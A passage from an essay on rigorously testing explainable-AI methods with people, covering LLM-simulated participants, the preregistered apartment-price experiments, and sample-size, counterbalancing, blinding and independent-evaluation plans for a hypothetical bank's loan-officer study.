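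The two best models matched the human study on six of nine statistical outcomes. They did well on predictions and badly on confidence. The paper concludes that language models can replicate most of the original study's findings, but six of nine is weak evidence because it is the best score from seven models. If every match were a coin toss and the models were independent, at least one of the seven would score six or more about 87% of the time. The original study may also have been in the models' training data.

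*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to score concept-based explanations, and cites Bombassei De Bona and colleagues as evidence that such scores tend to agree with human studies. It presents the models as a way to decide which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for those studies.

Comparisons outside explainable AI give reasons for caution about simulated participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models do not react as people do when a small change of wording alters the meaning of a question. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and shallow judgment that kept the model from simulating people accurately. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that simulated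 answers also depend on the model, the personality it is told to adopt and the order of the options.

More capable models will not necessarily simulate participants better. An explanation study needs participants who misread charts, forget examples and lose interest, and *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions earlier work in which simulated participants were unrealistically accurate. The CoAX team instead programmed its simulated users with strategies it had seen in 20 students, including poor ones such as ignoring the explanation. Across conditions, the simulated users' accuracy had a correlation of 0.988 with that of real participants. But the team had fitted the simulated users to those same participants, and on income data they scored 3 to 8 points below the real participants in every condition. The team says that conclusive claims require real user studies.

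A developer learns even less if it uses its own model as the participants. Suppose the bank's analytics team has a language model write explanations, then has the same model play 1,000 loan officers. The model may rate the explanations as clear because they match its own phrasing, and may miss the errors it made when writing them. The team can also change the instructions and rerun the study until the result looks good, at almost no cost. If the simulated officers gain 5 points from an explanation that does nothing for real ones, adding another 9,000 only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The team also wouldn't find out if busy officers never read the explanation.

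Simulation is safer for testing the questionnaire. *UnexpectedParrots* uses a language model's reasoning to find questions that groups of people might interpret differently, so that researchers can reword them before real participants answer. The bank could do the same with its instructions. If it also wanted to use simulated officers to choose between explanations, it should first publish the simulated results and then run the same test on real officers, using loans and explanations that the model has never seen.

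## A preregistered experiment on apartment prices and a protocol for testing explanations

Simulated officers may help the bank improve its questions, but it needs real ones to test whether its explanation works. It also needs a plan that it cannot quietly change after seeing the results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses for each of four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, and reported which hypotheses failed.

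### The same predictions on different screens

The participants, all crowd workers in the United States, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. It was also either "clear", displaying the amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, or a "black box" that gave only the predicted price. A fifth group had no model.

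The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. They made both versions give the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so almost any difference between the groups with a model had to come from how the screen presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group. They practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these were ordinary. The last two had too many bathrooms for their size, so the model priced them far too high. The researchers invented one of the two, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

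The team preregistered three hypotheses. The first was that people would be best at guessing the predictions of the clear two-feature model. The second was that on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people, they would follow the clear model more closely than the eight-feature black box. The third was that the groups would differ in how well they corrected the model's large mistakes, but the team did not predict which would do better. The figures below come from the version published in 2021. The first three columns are averages for the ordinary apartments.

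| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's | Error in estimating the price | Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
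| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | | | $331,000 | |

As expected, people were much better at guessing the predictions of the clear two-feature model. This is partly because they could see the amounts while they guessed and could calculate the answer. People who saw all eight amounts could also have calculated it, but they made the largest errors, which suggests that the calculation was too much work.

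People did not follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black box with eight features (P = 0.5). Having a model reduced the average error in price estimates by almost $100,000, but how the screen presented it made little difference. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment too high, and people who saw a clear model corrected this error less than people who saw a black box (P = 0.003).

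### Hypotheses that failed

Without a preregistration, a team could have reported only that people find clear, simple models easier to predict. This would have been true, but readers would not have known that the team had also expected people to follow such models more closely.

The team could also have added that people were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the clear two-feature model's predictions, but it had not preregistered a hypothesis about confidence. When the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices one-tenth as high, the difference in confidence was no longer significant (P = 0.30). The result for the three-bathroom apartment replicated (P < 0.001), and this time the team had predicted its direction.

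The team predicted twice more that people would follow the clear two-feature model more closely, and was wrong both times. Its third experiment, with 999 people in the analysis, used an additional measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weights for the two models did not differ significantly.

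In this experiment, clear models no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes. Participants had estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, so they may already have noticed the odd layouts. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments, the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment was unusual. People with a clear model again stayed closer to the wrong price when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

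This supports the idea less firmly than the paper suggests, because a significant effect without the warning and a non-significant one with it may not differ significantly. If the two estimates were equally precise, comparing them directly would give P ≈ 0.01 for the 726-square-foot apartment, but P ≈ 0.19 for an even smaller one.

Preregistration also has limits. The 2021 version describes the harm from clear models as contrary to the team's intuition, but the original hypothesis did not predict a direction, so readers have to take the team's word for this. Thousands of people took part, but the evidence about large mistakes comes from only three apartments, all with unusually many bathrooms, and a loan model may make quite different mistakes.

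### The bank's claim, task and main measure

The bank's analytics team should begin with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "officers make more correct decisions when they see the score and the three features than when they see only the score". "The features help officers" is too vague to test. The team should publish the claim and the rest of its plan in a public registry before collecting any data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, lists several registries, including AsPredicted, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used.

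The team should also check whether the explanation could help at all. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) presents a way to calculate how much an explanation could add to what people can do without it. For an earlier study of sentiment classification, the calculation suggests that most of the explanations could add almost nothing. This fits the study's results, but they were already known, so the calculation did not predict them. At the bank, officers can already see an applicant's debts and missed payments, so the explanation adds only how much each one affected the score.

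The participants should be the officers who will use the screen, and the task should be to decide on real past applications. However, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) point out in *Explainability in Focus*, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The test can therefore include only loans the bank granted, and its result may not hold for applicants the bank would normally refuse.

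The experiment must compare the score alone with the same score plus the three features. If the bank has enough officers, adding a group that sees a placebo explanation would show whether the explanation's content matters.

The team should choose one primary measure in advance, here the share of correct decisions. In the first apartment experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price for a real apartment with two bathrooms. But people who saw a clear model made larger errors in estimating the apartment's actual price (P < 0.001). A team that chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either harm or no effect. The bank should report time, opinions and reliance on wrong advice as secondary results.

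A preregistration can leave much about a study unspecified, as *No, this is not how it's supposed to be* (Bauer and colleagues, 2025) shows. They preregistered an experiment on whether explanations affect how developers build models, with four primary outcomes and 50 people in each of four groups. With four independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The public record also omits the smallest effect the study could detect. A comparison of two groups of 50 has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.56 standard deviations, about six times the average benefit Haag found from adding explanations to AI advice.

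### How many officers the bank needs

Suppose officers are right 70% of the time with the score alone, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 75%. If each officer makes one decision, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 officers per group.

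No bank would use 2,500 officers for one decision each, but having 32 officers per group judge 40 loans each would not be an adequate substitute, because decisions by the same officer are not independent. More loans give a better estimate of how good these officers are, but not of how good other officers would be. If a tenth of the variation in correctness lies between officers, this study would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the rise. The table shows how many officers it would need.

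| Loans per officer | Officers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,248 |
| 40 | 153 |
| 200 | 131 |
| No limit | 125 |

The bank needs at least 125 officers in each group, however many loans each officer judges. This number depends heavily on how much officers differ from one another. If differences between officers account for only 2% of the variation, 56 officers per group would be enough, with each judging 40 loans. The team should therefore estimate this share in a pilot.

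The bank needs far fewer officers if each one works both with and without the features. With 20 loans in each condition, it would need about 57 officers in total if the features help everyone equally, and about 88 if the true benefit varies between officers by 10 points around its average.

For complicated designs, a team can estimate statistical power by simulating the study many times and counting how often it detects the effect. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) did this for *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* and found that they needed 330 people judging 40 images each to have 82% power to detect a small-to-medium effect.

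### Order, blinding and exclusions

When officers work in both conditions, the order of the conditions matters. Pesenti and colleagues tested a different order effect, whether the timing of a model's mistakes matters. Their 713 participants saw blurred photos in which a fictitious AI had drawn a box around a face, and either confirmed the box or moved it.

In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of the photos for every participant, but its mistakes came mostly early, mostly late or evenly spread, depending on the group. Participants' accuracy was 75% or 76% in all three groups. On difficult photos where the AI's box was wrong, participants' boxes overlapped with it by 19% when most mistakes came early and by 24% in the other two groups. Early mistakes seem to have made people a little more sceptical. In the second experiment, people did two sessions and believed that the developers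 had updated the AI in between. The AI's performance in the first session did not significantly affect their agreement with it in the second.

These effects are small, but a 5-point difference is as large as the gain the bank is looking for, although the two are measured differently. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who saw correct answers first relied too much on the AI. The bank should therefore put the same number of model errors in each batch of loans, shuffle the loans within each batch and assign officers at random to four sequences.

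| Officers | First 20 loans | Next 20 loans |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Batch A, score only | Batch B, score and features |
| A quarter | Batch B, score only | Batch A, score and features |
| A quarter | Batch A, score and features | Batch B, score only |
| A quarter | Batch B, score and features | Batch A, score only |

This is called counterbalancing. As in the fairer test proposed for the Bosch engineers, it evens out practice and the difficulty of the batches, but officers who start with the features may use what they learned from them later. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the clear two-feature model made initial estimates closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions. The researchers therefore collected all initial estimates before introducing the model. The bank cannot do this, but it can check whether comparing only the first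 20 loans gives a similar result. If it expects a lot of carry-over, it should give each officer only one condition, as *CoAX* did with types of explanation, though this requires more officers.

Giving the screens neutral names and using a facilitator who does not know which one is new will help with blinding, although officers can still tell which screen has the features. A computer can score the decisions against the known outcomes, so no scorer can favour the new screen.

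The team should write its exclusion rules in advance and apply them equally in both conditions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues excluded one participant, who had reported technical problems, from the 1,000 in their third experiment.

### Analysis and release of materials

The analysis should treat both officers and loans as samples from larger groups, because the bank wants to know about other officers and future loans. Pesenti and colleagues treated people and photos this way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues allowed for differences between people but showed everyone the same apartments. This reduced noise but made the results depend more on those apartments. The bank could draw each officer's batches from a larger pool of loans.

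The team should write the analysis code before the study and test it on made-up data, though the team will probably still have to change something. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a public protocol with a version history, a record of each deviation as it happens and a clear separation between planned and exploratory analyses. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for novel claims. In the example with one decision per person, this would raise the required sample from about 1,250 to 2,120 per group.

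Finally, the team should release whatever others need to check or repeat the study. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the code and data behind all their figures and statistical tests, and Baer and colleagues released the code that generated their graphs. The bank cannot publish customers' applications, but it can publish the screens, instructions, analysis code and anonymised decisions, and let an outside auditor see the rest.

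### Keeping builders and testers apart

A preregistered study can still favour the team that planned it. The simplest remedy is for an outside team to choose the loans and run the sessions. But an outside team that hopes for more work from the bank also has a stake in the result. The contract should therefore guarantee that team payment and the right to publish, whatever the outcome.

If the bank cannot afford this, it can at least hide the conditions from the analysts, as in the software engineering experiment where the analysts saw the groups labelled only A and B. Analysts may still guess which group is which if officers take noticeably longer with the features, so they should finish analysing the accuracy data before they see the times. Hiding the conditions prevents analysts from favouring one screen, but it cannot correct an unfair choice of loans.

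In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a method design its test together. At the bank, the analytics team might expect a gain of 5 points and the head of credit risk might expect none. They would agree on the loans and the measure, and write down which results would change their minds. With 57 officers, the 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would rule out a 5-point gain, so the analytics team would have to concede. An estimate of 2 points would be consistent with both predictions, and it is better to agree beforehand that such a result would be inconclusive. The sceptic also has a stake in the result and could push for a task that is too hard for any explanation to help.

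In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before the researchers collect data, so a disappointing result does not prevent publication. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites the scheme at the journal *Cortex*. If developers of clinical software had published this way, readers could tell how much of the developers' higher success rate came from unpublished failures. The format suits academic teams better than the bank, which may not want to wait for reviewers before deciding about its screen.

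### DARPA's outside evaluator

From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a research program on explainable AI that was large enough that it could have supported independent testing. The program aimed to create AI systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). Eleven teams developed explanation methods, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

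DARPA originally planned for the developers to test their methods on one of two common problems that the evaluator would define. It dropped this plan because it thought exploring many approaches in many fields would be more valuable. The developers then designed and ran their own user studies. The evaluator created a system for scoring the study designs on their task, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis.

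An outside body judged how well the teams planned their studies, but the programme's own researchers ran them. Such a review can catch a missing control group or an unsuitable task, but it cannot show whether a team left out an unfavourable result. Nobody could compare the methods directly either, because the teams did not share a common problem. The evaluator could also have repeated one study from each development team, eleven studies in all.

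The programme's studies had about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager. About 10,800 took part alone, for example on Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. The guided participants were more exposed to the kind of pressure that Dell and colleagues measured in Bangalore.

Turek concludes that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions, and that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The slides give no effect sizes and no count of the studies that found the opposite. The apartment experiments give reason to doubt the second conclusion, because in three of the four, seeing how the model worked made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. A public register of all the programme's studies would have let readers count the results on each side.

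### Reusable designs and replications

In spring 2025, 20 researchers at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany returned to the idea of common tests. Stumpf and colleagues report that one participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. Two teams can therefore easily test the same method for different properties and have no results to compare. The researchers drafted reusable test designs for three settings: classifying tumours, screening job applicants and allocating intensive-care beds.

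In the intensive-care design, nurses choose which patient should get a free bed, then see the AI's ranking and make a final choice. One group sees only the ranking, while two others also see explanations, with a different kind for each group. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong advice. This design is sound. In the tumour design, the AI makes only 3 mistakes in 20 images, so that participants do not lose trust in it. That is realistic, but each participant provides very little evidence about how well people catch the AI's mistakes.

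Nava Tintarev told the seminar that explainable AI has few replications and described a series of them on group recommender systems, which suggest something, such as a restaurant, for people with different tastes. The design choices included the baseline, the difficulty of the task, whether each person sees one version or several, and whether the evaluator is "internal" or "external". The published summary does not define these two terms or give results, so it does not show whether explanations do worse when outsiders test them.

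A replication is independent of the original study only in the parts it changes. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports an "independent validation" with 63 new participants and explanations from a different language model. Ratings of understanding and trust rose again, but the questionnaire and the seven scenarios were the same. If people give high ratings because they like having an explanation, new participants will too. The second apartment experiment is limited in a similar way because the same team repeated its own design. The repeat makes it unlikely that the results were due to chance, but an outside team might have chosen different mistakes.

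*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a standard document for each explanation method, covering what the method can explain, how people interact with it, how usable and secure it is, and how researchers have validated it. The paper includes an example for LIME. For the bank, a fact sheet would show whether anyone had tested a method on loan officers. But developers would often complete the sheet themselves, and the studies they list may be poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI evaluations in general. One of its questions, which outsiders can check, is whether a public, dated plan existed before the developers built the evaluation.

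### Costs and objections

Good studies can be cheap if they use crowd workers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid their 3,800 participants about $7,300 in total, not counting platform fees. Specialists cost more. At three minutes per loan, 57 officers judging 40 loans each would need 114 hours, and two groups of 153 would need 612. That much time is reasonable for a screen that hundreds of officers will use every day, but not for every early version. The bank could improve the screen with small pilots and run the full protocol only on the version it intends to install.

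Preregistration did not discourage discovery in the apartment study, though some researchers may worry that it has this effect. When the team noticed something unexpected, it labelled its additional analyses as unplanned and preregistered a new experiment to test its explanation. This approach required more experiments and more participants.

A fixed protocol may also not suit every use. Stumpf and colleagues consider decision accuracy irrelevant when the user is an auditor who needs to understand the system. Small design choices can also change the result. The intensive-care design asks nurses to decide before they see the AI's advice, but when the apartment team asked people to estimate prices first, the harm from clear models disappeared. If the bank's officers normally see the score straight away, a test that makes them decide first could miss a real problem. Sokol and Flach want an agreed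 protocol, like randomised trials in medicine, but accept that standard user studies "are not a silver bullet". A standard could require every team to state its claim, comparison and main measure in advance, but let the intended use determine the task.

Developers can fairly object that outsiders may misuse their method. SHAP scores, for example, depend on how the software fills in unknown features, and an outside team might choose badly or explain the chart poorly to participants. The developers should therefore set up the method, write the instructions and try both on a few practice cases. They should confirm in writing that everything works as intended, before anyone assigns officers to conditions. After that, they should not change anything or attend the sessions. If they blame the set-up for a poor result, readers can compare the complaint with what they approved.
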